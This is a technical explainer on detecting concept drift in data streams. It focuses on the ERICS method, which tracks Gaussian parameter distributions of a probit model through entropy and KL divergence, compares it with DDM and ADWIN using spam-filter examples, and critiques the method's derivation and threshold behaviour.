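# Detecting distribution shift in continually trained neural networks by tracking parameter uncertainty

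## What are concept drift and parameter uncertainty?

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a machine-learning model's data. A model trained only once tends to become less accurate as new data diverge from its training data. A model that keeps learning can adapt, but its operators may still want to know that a change occurred so that they can discard old data, retrain, or look for a fault upstream. Drift detectors raise an alarm when they detect such a change, and most do so by tracking the model's errors. A smaller group tracks the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. These detectors give each parameter a probability distribution, with a centre and a spread that represents uncertainty about the parameter's value, and raise an alarm when successive distributions diverge. The clearest example is ERICS (Effective and Robust Identification of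 Concept Shift), from Haug and Kasneci's *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020). Related methods use the gradients of the model's fit (score vectors) or the probability of the new data averaged over a distribution of parameters (model evidence).

### Learning from a stream

A data stream is a possibly endless sequence of observations that arrive over time. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) represents it as a series of time steps, each with some inputs and their labels. In a spam filter, for example, the inputs are the words in an email, and the label is "spam" or "not spam", which the user supplies by junking the message or keeping it. The filter has one weight per word, and a positive weight pushes its prediction towards spam.

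When an email arrives, the filter first predicts its label. Once the true label arrives, an evaluator records whether the prediction was right, and then the learning algorithm adjusts the weights. This is called test-then-train, or prequential, learning. Because the filter makes a prediction on every email before training on it, it doesn't need a separate test set, which would become outdated anyway. The average score is somewhat pessimistic because it includes the early mistakes of an untrained filter. A sliding window or a fading factor that discounts old results reduces this effect.

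### What can change, and how fast

Write $X$ for the words of an email and $Y$ for its label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(Y,X) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X).$$

$P(X)$ describes how often each kind of email arrives, and $P(Y\mid X)$ describes how likely an email with given words is to be spam. Concept drift is any change in the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ between two points in time. Real drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Virtual drift, or covariate drift, is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. If the user joins a mailing list and receives many more newsletters, which she keeps as she would have before, the drift is virtual. If she tires of newsletters and starts marking them as spam, the drift is real because the same words now have a different label.

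*A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* uses spam as an example of drift because users' preferences change and spammers keep devising ways around the filter. The kind of drift spammers cause depends on how the filter represents an email. Spelling "prize" as "pr1ze" creates an input the filter hasn't seen before, which changes $P(X)$. Filling a scam with the vocabulary of ordinary invoices changes what those words imply about the label, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

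Virtual drift can still require a model to learn. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates "zoom-in" virtual drift, in which the data concentrate on part of the familiar inputs, from "expansionary" virtual drift, in which inputs come from a region that is new to the model. Expansionary drift occurs, for example, when an email filter's owner moves to Lisbon and begins to receive Portuguese mail. The filter has to learn weights for Portuguese words, so its parameters move even though nothing about the English emails has changed. Parameter movement alone is therefore not enough to infer real drift.

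Drifts also differ in timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start, its end and its width, which is the distance between the two. A sudden drift has width zero, as when a new spam campaign begins overnight. In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist while a growing share of observations comes from the new one, as when a spammer tries a fresh template on a tenth of his messages, then half, then all. In an incremental drift, a single concept evolves through intermediate stages. In a recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, as tax-refund scams do every spring. These terms are not used consistently, and the textbook chapter *Dealing with Change* treats "gradual" and "incremental" as the same thing.

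The speed of a drift affects how hard it is to detect. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that the detectors generally did worse on gradual drift, which produces no abrupt jump in performance.

### Detectors that track errors

The standard approach assumes that a learner's error rate will fall or level off while the data stay stable, so a significant rise suggests drift. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which tracks the running error rate $p_i$ after $i$ examples and its standard deviation $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. DDM stores the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ when their sum is lowest as $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$. It issues a warning when $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{min}+2s_{min}$ and declares drift at $p_{min}+3s_{min}$. The learner then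 starts again from the examples seen since the warning. Suppose the spam filter has misclassified 5% of its first 1,000 emails, and $p_i+s_i$ is at its lowest so far. Then $s_{min}$ is about 0.007, and the drift threshold is about 7.1%. If the error rate on new emails jumps to 20%, $p_i+s_i$ takes roughly a hundred more emails to reach that threshold.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, avoids the long memory that slows DDM. It keeps a window of recent errors, compares the mean error in an older part with the mean in a newer part, and signals drift when the gap exceeds a threshold that gets smaller as both parts grow longer. The window grows while the errors look stable and shrinks when they change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly the data will change, and proved bounds on its false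 positive and false negative rates.

Both methods work with almost any classifier, and their alarms are easy to interpret. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) note in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that the approach needs labels, reacts to noise, and can miss a drift that leaves accuracy unchanged. Its performance also depends heavily on the classifier it monitors. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM took an average of 2,689 observations to detect a drift with a naive Bayes classifier and 358 with an adaptive decision tree. It missed 70% of the drifts with naive Bayes and 80% with the tree.

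### A weight with a spread

An ordinary filter stores one number, a weight, for the word "prize". A filter with a parameter distribution stores two, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define a Gaussian over the values the weight might take. With a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 95% of the probability lies between 0.61 and 1.39. A filter with $K$ words usually stores $K$ such pairs and treats the weights as independent.

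ERICS takes its version of this idea from FIRES, a method for choosing which input features to keep, which Haug, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Model Inherent Variable Importance for Stable Online Feature Selection*, built on a probit model. A probit model adds up the weights of the words present and turns the sum into a probability through $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When the weights are Gaussian, the model averages over all their possible values, and the result has a closed form:

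$$P(y=1\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j \mu_j x_j}{\sqrt{1+\sum_j \sigma_j^2x_j^2}}\right).$$

For an email whose only known word is "prize", with $\mu=1$ and $x=1$, the predicted probability of spam is 84.1% if the weight's standard deviation is 0, 83.7% if it is 0.2, and 76.0% if it is 1. Uncertainty about the parameter moves the prediction towards 50%.

Uncertainty about a prediction differs from uncertainty about the parameters, and it can be high even when the parameters are almost certain. Suppose "meeting" occurs equally often in spam and in ordinary mail. After a million emails, its weight is very near zero with a tiny spread, but the filter still gives an email containing only that word a 50% chance of being spam. More data would not reduce this uncertainty, because the word is equally common in both kinds of mail. Conversely, a weight with a very large spread has no effect on the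 prediction for an email that lacks the corresponding word.

### Posterior or fitted distribution?

There are two ways to obtain the mean and variance, and they do not yield the same object. Bayes' rule multiplies the distribution held before the data (the prior) by the likelihood of the data and rescales the product:

$$P(\theta\mid \text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The result is a posterior. Its spread expresses how much the data, under the model's assumptions, leave open about the weight. FIRES instead treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as ordinary adjustable numbers, collects them in $\psi$, and after each observation moves them a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the observed label more probable:

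$$\psi' = \psi+\alpha\,\nabla_\psi \log P(y\mid x,\psi).$$

Haug, Pawelczyk and colleagues prefer gradient steps because they are fast, but mention online variational Bayes, which approximates a posterior step by step, as an alternative.

The methods give different results after a single email. In this example, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$ before an email containing the word "prize" arrives. Each method then updates once, with $\alpha=0.01$ for the gradient step.

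| Label that arrives | Mean and standard deviation by Bayes' rule | Mean and standard deviation by gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (expected) | 1.012 and 0.1985 | 1.003 and 0.1994 |
| Not spam (a surprise) | 0.941 and 0.1969 | 0.985 and 0.2028 |

The posterior narrows whichever label arrives, because either label is further evidence about a weight that the model assumes is constant. (A Bayesian learner that allows for drift needs an extra rule to widen the posterior again.) The fitted distribution, by contrast, narrows after an expected label and widens after a surprising one. This is convenient for detecting drift, but it means that the fitted spread does not measure how much evidence has accumulated. The spread also depends on the learning rate, and the labels do not always determine it. For emails with "prize" alone, a mean of 1 with no spread and a mean of 1.41 with a standard deviation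 of 1 give exactly the same prediction, 84.1%, so no number of such emails could favour one pair over the other.

### Entropy and KL divergence

To turn movement in a distribution into a number, ERICS uses two quantities from information theory. Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. For a single Gaussian weight it is

$$h=\tfrac12\left(1+\ln 2\pi+\ln\sigma^2\right),$$

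in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The mean does not appear in it. Haug and Kasneci gloss entropy as the average number of bits needed to encode a sample, which for a continuous distribution is only an analogy, since differential entropy can fall below zero.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. From a new Gaussian to an old one it is

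$$D_{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\sigma_{new}^2+(\mu_{old}-\mu_{new})^2}{\sigma_{old}^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma_{old}^2}{\sigma_{new}^2}\right).$$

It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is not symmetric, so the order matters.

Suppose the mean of the weight for "prize" moves from 1.00 to 1.10 and its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.21. The entropy rises by 0.0488 nats, from −0.1905 to −0.1417, entirely because the spread is wider. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old is 0.1275 nats, with 0.125 due to the shift in the mean and 0.0025 due to the change in spread. The divergence from old to new is 0.1157 nats.

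Because of the denominator $\sigma_{old}^2$, a given shift in the mean contributes more when the old distribution was narrower. If the old standard deviation had been 0.02 instead of 0.20, the same shift of 0.10 would have contributed 12.5 nats, a hundred times as much.

### Why read the parameters at all?

Nobody can observe $P(Y\mid X)$ in a live stream, but the operator has a model that approximates it and is updated with each new batch of data. Haug and Kasneci conclude that the model's parameters at time $t$ are the "most current information about the active concept", and that a detector should therefore look for drift in them.

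An error rate, by comparison, summarizes the whole relation between inputs and targets in one number, so changes can cancel out. For example, suppose every email contains either "prize" or "invoice", equally often, and 90% of the "prize" emails and 80% of the "invoice" emails are spam. A filter that marks everything as spam errs 15% of the time. If the two percentages swap, the filter still marks everything as spam and its error rate stays the same, so DDM and ADWIN have no rise to detect. But the best probit weight for "prize" falls from 1.28 to 0.84, and the one for "invoice" rises by the same amount. A detector that reads the weights could in principle detect this change and identify the words concerned. Haug and Kasneci count this link to individual inputs among the main attractions of their method, along with its low memory use, since the detector needs no access to the emails themselves.

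Tracking parameters still requires labels, because a supervised learner cannot update its weights without them. The argument also assumes that the weights have caught up with the data and that little besides real drift moves them, but neither assumption always holds. Haug and Kasneci point out that parameters change a great deal early in training, even if the concept is stable, and in their experiments they ignored every alarm in the first 80 batches. They also concede that a drift can go unnoticed if the parameter distribution does not change while it happens. If a model is too simple to represent the true relation, its best weights depend on which emails are common, so purely virtual drift can shift them too.

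## How does ERICS turn parameter uncertainty into an alarm?

For every batch of labelled data, ERICS updates a probit model that has an independent Gaussian distribution for each weight, measures how far these distributions have moved since the previous batch, and averages this movement over recent batches. It raises an alarm if the average has risen by more than a threshold. Haug and Kasneci wrote the method for any model and any parameter distribution, but worked it out in full only for this model and distribution.

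### How a label changes a weight

Every weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Haug and colleagues left out the intercept, the constant that most linear models add to the weighted sum, because it isn't tied to any particular input. Without an intercept, a spam filter gives an email containing none of the words it uses as inputs a 50% chance of being spam, however common spam is.

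Let $y=+1$ stand for spam and $y=-1$ for everything else. The earlier formula for the averaged prediction then covers both labels:

$$P(y\mid x,\psi)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{y\sum_j\mu_jx_j}{\rho},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{1+\sum_j\sigma_j^2x_j^2}.$$

The factor $\rho$ appears because the variances of two random variables add. $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. When the weights are random, $a$ is also Gaussian, with mean $\sum_j\mu_jx_j$ and variance $\sum_j\sigma_j^2x_j^2$. Averaging $\Phi(a)$ over the weights therefore gives the probability that the standard normal variable falls below this Gaussian $a$, and the variance of their difference is $\rho^2$.

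With $\phi$ for the standard normal density, the gradients of the log-probability that FIRES follows are

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial\mu_j}=\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\,\frac{y\,x_j}{\rho},\qquad
\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial\sigma_j}=-\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\,\frac{z\,\sigma_j\,x_j^2}{\rho^2}.$$

For a word that occurs in the email, the sign of the second gradient depends only on $z$, so $\sigma_j$ falls after an expected label (positive $z$) and rises after a surprising one (negative $z$). A larger $\sigma_j$ pulls the prediction towards 50%, which is an improvement when the label that arrived had a probability below 50%. On the first email all the means are zero, so $z$ is zero and only the means move.

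Confident errors have by far the largest effect on $\sigma$. In the earlier example of an email containing only "prize", where the mean was 1, a correct prediction lowered $\sigma$ by about 0.0006 and an error raised it by 0.0028. If the mean is 3, a correct prediction lowers it by only 0.00003, while an error raises it by 0.018. The ratio of the increase to the decrease equals the odds the filter assigned to the label it predicted, about 5 to 1 in the first case and 610 to 1 in the second.

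$\sigma$ therefore stabilizes when the filter's probabilities are right. If the filter gives a kind of email an 83.7% chance of being spam, and 83.7% of such emails are spam, it makes about five correct predictions for every error, and the narrowing from correct predictions cancels the widening from errors on average. When a change in the concept makes errors more frequent than the filter's probabilities imply, $\sigma$ grows, which is the rise in uncertainty that Haug and Kasneci expect after a drift. A drift that makes the labels more predictable shrinks $\sigma$, although the means still move.

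The size of the inputs also matters, because the step in a parameter's mean is proportional to $x_j$ and the step in its spread to $x_j^2$. If a word is absent from an email, the mean and spread of its parameter don't change. The parameter for an input measured in thousands would receive much larger updates than the parameter for an input that is either 0 or 1, which is a good reason for the advice in Haug and Kasneci's code repository to normalize continuous inputs and convert categories to numbers.

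In the ERICS experiments, each batch held between 10 and 100 observations, and the model made ten passes over each batch, or 50 for a stream of handwritten digits. ERICS counts time in batches, so a "step" below means one batch, including all the passes over it.

### How far did the distributions move?

After each update, ERICS compares the new parameter distribution $P_t$ with the previous one, $P_{t-1}$. It adds the change in differential entropy to the KL divergence from new to old and takes the absolute value:

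$$d_t=\left|\,h(P_t)-h(P_{t-1})+D_{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})\,\right|.$$

Haug and Kasneci derive this from a change in model evidence, through a chain of proportionalities that do not all hold. Whatever its justification, the statistic is easy to compute for $K$ independent Gaussian weights. The entropy change contains half the log of the variance ratio, new over old, and the KL divergence contains the same term with the opposite sign. The logs cancel, leaving

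$$d_t=\frac12\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_{t,k}^2+(\mu_{t,k}-\mu_{t-1,k})^2}{\sigma_{t-1,k}^2}-K\right|.$$

In the earlier one-weight example, the entropy change of 0.0488 nats and the KL divergence of 0.1275 add up to 0.1763, and the short formula gives the same number.

Any shift in a weight's mean, in either direction, increases the sum inside the absolute value bars, while a change in its variance can increase or reduce the sum. Because ERICS takes the absolute value after summing over the weights, shrinking variances in some weights can offset a shift in another weight's mean.

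Consider a filter with two words, "prize" and "invoice", both with an old variance of 0.04. In a quiet step, both means move by 0.01 and both variances fall to 0.0396. Each word contributes $(0.0396+0.0001)/0.04=0.9925$, so

$$d_t=\tfrac12\,|\,0.9925+0.9925-2\,|=0.0075.$$

Now suppose "prize" changes its meaning. Its mean moves by 0.20 and its variance rises to 0.044, while "invoice" behaves as before. "Prize" contributes $(0.044+0.04)/0.04=2.1$, and

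$$d_t=\tfrac12\,|\,2.1+0.9925-2\,|\approx0.546.$$

The statistic is about 73 times its quiet value. The shift in the mean adds 0.5 and the wider variance adds 0.05, while the term for "invoice" subtracts slightly less than 0.004. In this example, the growth in uncertainty is a minor part of the signal, even though the argument for the method emphasizes it.

### Comparing recent movement with earlier movement

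A single step can be large by chance, so ERICS averages the last $M$ values:

$$MA_t=\frac1M\sum_{i=t-M+1}^{t}d_i.$$

With $M=5$, the drift step raises the average by 0.108, from 0.0075 to about 0.115. With $M=50$, the same step would raise it by only 0.011. This is why Haug and Kasneci warn that a large $M$ can hide small or brief drifts. A drift that takes the model many batches to learn produces several large steps, which accumulate in the average.

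ERICS then adds up the changes in the average over a window of $W$ steps and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the threshold $\alpha_t$. The sum looks like a record of everything that happened in the window, but the intermediate averages cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{j=t-W+1}^{t}(MA_j-MA_{j-1})=MA_t-MA_{t-W}.$$

So the test depends only on the current average and the average $W$ steps ago, and an implementation can compare them with one subtraction.

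If $M = W$, ERICS compares the average over the last $M$ steps with the average over the $M$ steps before them. If $M > W$, the two averages share some steps, which cancel out. Haug and Kasneci used $M=100$ and $W=50$ on three of their synthetic streams, so the difference depends only on the latest 50 batches and the 50 that came 100 batches earlier. On a stream of motion-sensor data, they used $M=25$ and $W=50$, which leaves a gap of 25 batches between the two averages.

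The subtraction also makes ERICS respond to increases in how fast the weights move. If the weights move by the same relative amount in every batch, $d_t$ is constant, the two averages are equal, and no alarm follows, even if the weights end up far from where they began. Haug and Kasneci chose this design because gradient training usually moves the weights a lot at first, then less as the model approaches the best weights for the current concept. A drift changes those best weights, so movement increases again. The design suits sudden drift well. In a slow, steady incremental drift, ERICS is most likely to detect the beginning, because that is when the rate changes.

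### The threshold and its decay

ERICS has no fixed threshold. When an alarm occurs, it sets $\alpha_t$ equal to the rise that triggered it, on the view that further changes of this size are probably after-effects of the same drift. It then lowers the threshold at each step by

$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}\,(1-\beta\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of steps since the last alarm and $\beta$ is a small constant that the user chooses. In Haug and Kasneci's pseudocode the threshold is lowered first and the comparison comes afterwards.

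The two-word filter shows how these rules interact. Let $M=W=5$ and $\beta=0.001$, and suppose that the threshold has fallen to 0.05 by the drift step and that nothing changes at the other steps.

| Steps after the drift | Average now | Average 5 steps earlier | Rise | Threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11525 | 0.00750 | 0.10775 | 0.05000 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.11525 | 0.00750 | 0.10775 | 0.10764 | Yes |
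| 5 | 0.00750 | 0.11525 | −0.10775 | 0.10764 | No |
| 10 | 0.00750 | 0.00750 | 0 | 0.10551 | No |

One step after the drift, the large value is still in the average, so the rise is the same as before. The threshold has fallen by 0.1%, and ERICS raises a second alarm. The same thing happens at steps 2, 3 and 4, which makes five alarms for one drift. These repeats are sensitive to small changes in the values. If the first quiet value after the drift were below about 0.00696 instead of 0.0075, the average would fall just below the threshold and ERICS would raise no alarm at step 1. An operator is better off treating a run of adjacent alarms as a single event.

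From step 5 to step 9, the earlier average contains the drift and the current one does not, so the rise is negative. A second drift during this period is hard to detect. If an identical drift occurred at step 7, the two large values would balance until step 10, when ERICS would raise an alarm three steps late. If it occurred at step 5, ERICS would miss it completely, because the two values would balance until the second one left the current average. With $M$ and $W$ both at 50, this would require two equal drifts exactly 50 batches apart.

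The decay starts slowly and speeds up, because $\Delta$ grows by one at each step. After $n$ steps without an alarm, the fraction of the threshold that remains is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-i\beta)\approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\,n(n+1)}{2}\right).$$

After an alarm, the threshold halves in about 37 steps for $\beta=0.001$ and about 117 for $\beta=0.0001$. A tenfold change in $\beta$ therefore changes the halving time by a factor of only about three, the square root of ten. A hundred steps after an alarm, however, 60% of the threshold remains with the smaller $\beta$ and about 0.5% with the larger one.

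Haug and Kasneci suggest starting with $\beta = 0.0001$. They compared three values on a stream of network traffic with four artificial drifts, and larger values produced more alarms. For sudden drifts they preferred a small $\beta$, which gives the model time to adapt before ERICS becomes sensitive again. The right value also depends on the batch size, because 117 steps cover 1,170 observations in batches of 10 but 11,700 in batches of 100.

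The threshold can approach zero, so after a long enough quiet period, ERICS will raise an alarm if the current average exceeds the earlier one by any amount. Even on a stable stream, noise in the updates will eventually cause such a rise. DDM and ADWIN scale their thresholds to the variation expected from chance and to the amount of data, while ERICS's threshold reflects only the size of the last alarm and the time since. $\beta$ therefore does not correspond to any particular false alarm rate, and an operator can only find out how often ERICS will raise false alarms by running it on data known to be stable.

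### Which inputs changed?

The same procedure works for a single weight. ERICS computes

$$d_{t,k}=\frac12\left|\frac{\sigma_{t,k}^2+(\mu_{t,k}-\mu_{t-1,k})^2}{\sigma_{t-1,k}^2}-1\right|$$

for weight $k$, keeps a separate moving average of it, and compares the rise with a separate threshold $\alpha_k$. The probit model has exactly one weight per input, so an alarm for a weight is also an alarm for an input. In the two-word example, the drift step gives 0.55 for "prize" and 0.00375 for "invoice", the latter unchanged from a quiet step. With $M=5$, the average for "prize" rises by about 0.109 and the average for "invoice" does not move. Haug and Kasneci illustrated the idea on images of handwritten digits, where each pixel had its own alarm.

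An alarm for an input is limited evidence about that input, because the change may involve another input that usually appears with it. A surprising email shifts the means of all its words with the same input value by the same amount. If emails containing both "prize" and "click" stop being spam, the filter lowers both means, and it can separate the two words only when it sees emails that contain one without the other. The independent Gaussians cannot record that the words usually appear together.

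A given shift counts for more when the old distribution was narrow, so the per-input alarms are also more sensitive to words the model was already confident about. The shift that contributes 0.5 for "prize" would contribute only 0.02 for a rare word whose variance is still close to its starting value of 1. This is sensible if the fitted spread measures confidence well.

A stream with 562 inputs, as in the motion-sensor data, has 562 thresholds, and the published rule does not adjust for their number. If each input had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a given batch, independently of the others, 43% of batches would contain at least one false alarm.

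Computing the global statistic takes one pass over the weights, so the time grows in proportion to $K$. Each per-input statistic takes constant time, and computing all of them also takes time proportional to $K$. The computation is this fast because ERICS treats the weights as independent. A single Gaussian with correlations between all 562 weights would need 158,203 distinct variances and covariances instead of 562 variances, and computing the KL divergence would involve inverting a matrix. The pseudocode lists the last $M+1$ parameter distributions among its inputs, but an implementation can keep just the two most recent ones and a list of past values of $d_t$. For per-input alarms, it needs such a list for every input.

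### What the published software does

The code repository and the later documentation describe the same main steps as the paper and give some practical details that the paper omits. The later version is part of float, a software package for evaluating learning methods on data streams. Haug (2022) lists that version's settings and defaults in *module change_detection.erics*.

| Setting | Role | Values in the paper | Default in float |
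|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Steps in each moving average | 25 to 100 | 50 |
| $W$ | Steps between the two averages | 20 to 50 | 50 |
| $\beta$ | Decay of the threshold | 0.0001 or 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | Passes over each batch | 10 or 50 | 10 |
| Learning rate for $\mu$ | Size of steps in the means | 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate for $\sigma$ | Size of steps in the spreads | 0.01 | 0.01 |

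Haug and Kasneci chose the values in the paper by grid search, and the best combination varied between data sets. The last three settings control training, but they affect the alarms as directly as the first three. A higher learning rate for $\mu$ makes the means move further in each batch, and the statistic squares that distance. Changing the learning rate of a running model could therefore set off an alarm even if the data has not changed.

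Both versions of the software take batches of inputs and labels and train their own probit model inside the detector. In float's demonstration, a decision tree and a logistic regression make the predictions, and ERICS runs a third model alongside them. An alarm is therefore based on the weights of this third model, not directly on the parameters of the model in use. The claim that ERICS does not need the data is also only partly true. Comparing the distributions requires only means and variances, but the packaged detector has to see every observation to produce them.

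The repository's example reports global and per-input alarms separately, giving each per-input alarm as a time step and the input's position in the data. It checks for per-input alarms only when there is no global alarm, so anyone who copies it unchanged will learn that the whole model has drifted but not which inputs were responsible. It is better to check both. In float, the two checks are separate functions.

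Unlike DDM, ERICS issues no warnings before an alarm, and by default the float library does not reset it afterwards. The probit model keeps updating from its current weights at its usual pace. The operator decides whether to retrain the model in use or leave it alone.

Two descriptions in the documentation could mislead someone writing a new implementation. The ERICS page describes the moving average as an average of KL divergences, but the paper's formula also includes the change in entropy. In the two-word example, the KL divergence alone would be 0.504 for the drift step and 0.00255 for the quiet one, while the full formula gives 0.546 and 0.0075. The ERICS page also calls the setting for the initial spread a variance. The corresponding FIRES page, *module feature_selection.fires* (Haug, 2022), calls it a standard deviation, which is what the update rule requires. The two are equal at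 the starting value of 1 but differ as soon as training begins. Using a standard deviation of 0.2 where the formula for $d_t$ expects a variance of 0.04 would reduce the contribution of a 0.20 shift in the mean from 0.5 to 0.1.

With $M$ and $W$ both at 50, ERICS needs 100 values of $d_t$ to complete both averages, but the software evidently starts raising alarms sooner. In float's *prequential concept drift detection*, a demonstration with the default settings on data from an intelligence test, ERICS raised 11 alarms by step 21, including at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The weights were still far from settled, and the averages were based on only a few values. Haug and Kasneci excluded the first 80 batches from their own evaluation, but completing both averages with $M=100$ and $W=50$ takes 150.

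The repository invites users to add other base models at marked places in the code. The statistic is easy to extend because it needs only a mean and a variance for each parameter. Training is harder because the averaged prediction of a neural network has no closed form. FIRES approximates it by drawing several sets of weights from the parameter distribution, five by default, and averaging the network's outputs. It then backpropagates through each draw to get the gradients. The resulting updates to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain sampling noise, which a detector of parameter movement would pick up along with any drift. A network also lacks a one-to-one link between weights and inputs. FIRES handles this by averaging the parameters in each layer along an input's paths to the output and adding up the averages, but in a fully connected network the paths from different inputs share every weight after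 the first layer.

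## Does the ERICS statistic measure drift?

The ERICS statistic usually grows when a model's parameters move a long way, but it can also be zero after a substantial change. Haug and Kasneci derive it from a change in model evidence, and the derivation fails at its first step. The threshold also causes recurring false alarms on stable streams and makes the method miss slow, steady drift. These objections come from working through the formulas, not from a published critique. Replacing the statistic with the plain KL divergence would remove some of them.

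### Where the derivation fails

Haug and Kasneci associate drift with a difference in model evidence, the averaged probability of the labels, between the old parameter distribution and the new one:

$$\int P(Y\mid X,\theta)\,\big[P_{old}(\theta)-P_{new}(\theta)\big]\,d\theta.$$

They then drop the likelihood, $P(Y\mid X,\theta)$, and call the result proportional to

$$\int P_{old}(\theta)\,d\theta-\int P_{new}(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

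Every probability density integrates to 1, so this is 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the data. The likelihood could come out of the integral only if it were the same for all weights, and it isn't. For an email containing only "prize", the probability of a spam label is 97.7% with a weight of 2 and 2.3% with a weight of −2.

The next step puts the log of the old density into both integrals:

$$\int P_{old}(\theta)\log P_{old}(\theta)\,d\theta-\int P_{new}(\theta)\log P_{old}(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

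This is usually not zero, so it cannot be proportional to zero. The rest of the algebra is correct and gives the sum of the entropy change and the KL divergence.

The first and last expressions have the same form. Each takes a function of the weights and subtracts its average under the new parameter distribution from its average under the old one. The function is the likelihood of the labels in the first expression, but in the last it is the log density of the old parameter distribution, which contains no inputs or labels.

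As a result, the statistic can be large even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the mean of the weight for "prize" moves from 1 to 1.096 and its standard deviation grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The filter still gives an email containing only "prize" an 83.7% chance of being spam, so the evidence for either label is unchanged. But the ERICS statistic is 2.74, five times its value at the drift step in the earlier two-word example.

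The ERICS statistic can also miss a change in the model's prediction. Suppose the weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as every weight in ERICS does, and moves to a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The probability of spam rises from 50% to 64.7%, but the statistic is exactly zero.

### What the statistic measures

The negative log density, $-\log P_{old}(\theta)$, measures how surprising a set of weights $\theta$ is under the old distribution. ERICS averages this surprise over draws from the new distribution and subtracts the average over the old distribution's own draws:

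$$d=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{new}[-\log P_{old}(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{old}[-\log P_{old}(\theta)]\,\Big|.$$

For a Gaussian weight, surprise depends on the squared distance from the old mean, in units of the old variance. Draws from the old distribution have an average squared distance of 1, so the statistic is half the difference between the new draws' average and 1.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a sample version of the same quantity to test whether a batch of images came from the same source as a generative model's training data. Such models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so the paper checks whether the average surprise of the batch is close to the model's entropy, and treats a large gap in either direction as a sign of unfamiliar data. In ERICS, the old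 parameter distribution takes the place of the generative model, and draws from the new distribution take the place of the images.

Their test often worked well. With a model trained on photographs of house numbers, it flagged 98% of pairs of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles, and only 1% of pairs of new house numbers. But Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the test compares only averages, so it can miss differences between distributions. With one model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 letters and 5% of batches of new clothing pictures. The surprise values for letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. A test that used the images themselves flagged every batch of letters.

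### A changed distribution with a statistic of zero

Haug and Kasneci state that their expression is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. Identical distributions do give zero, but so do others. For a single weight, the statistic is zero whenever

$$\sigma_{new}^2+(\mu_{new}-\mu_{old})^2=\sigma_{old}^2.$$

Moving from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75 satisfies this condition, because 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old is 0.144 nats. The entropy falls by the same amount, so the two terms cancel.

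The mistake does not affect the property that Haug and Kasneci set out to prove. They call a detector "model-aware" if the parameters have diverged whenever it detects a drift. ERICS meets this definition because a positive statistic implies that the distributions differ, although the statistic can also be zero when they differ.

A single batch rarely moves a weight as far as in this example, but the same cancellation affects much smaller steps. In the quiet step of the two-word example, both means moved by 0.01, both variances fell by 1%, and the statistic was 0.0075. If the mean of "prize" moves by 0.0265 instead and all else stays the same, the statistic falls almost to zero, while the KL divergence correctly rises from 0.0026 to 0.0101 nats. Any shift in that mean between 0.01 and 0.036 gives a lower statistic than the quiet step. A weak drift can therefore make the statistic fall before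 a stronger one makes it rise, and ERICS raises alarms only for rises.

When there is no drift, the ERICS statistic mostly measures how much the weWeights' fitted distributions are narrowing. If a weight's variance changes by 1% and its mean stays the same, the statistic is 0.005 and the KL divergence is about 0.000025. A change in the mean alone would have to be a tenth of a standard deviation to produce the same 0.005. The statistic is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the fitted variance, which does not measure evidence.

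### Cancellation across weights

In the global statistic, shrinking variances in some weights can completely hide a drift in another. At the drift step, "prize" contributes 2.1 − 1 = +1.1 to the sum. If the filter has eleven other words whose means don't change while their variances fall by 10%, each contributes −0.1, and the total is zero. The KL divergence is still 0.53 nats, because its per-weight contributions are never negative and so can't cancel.

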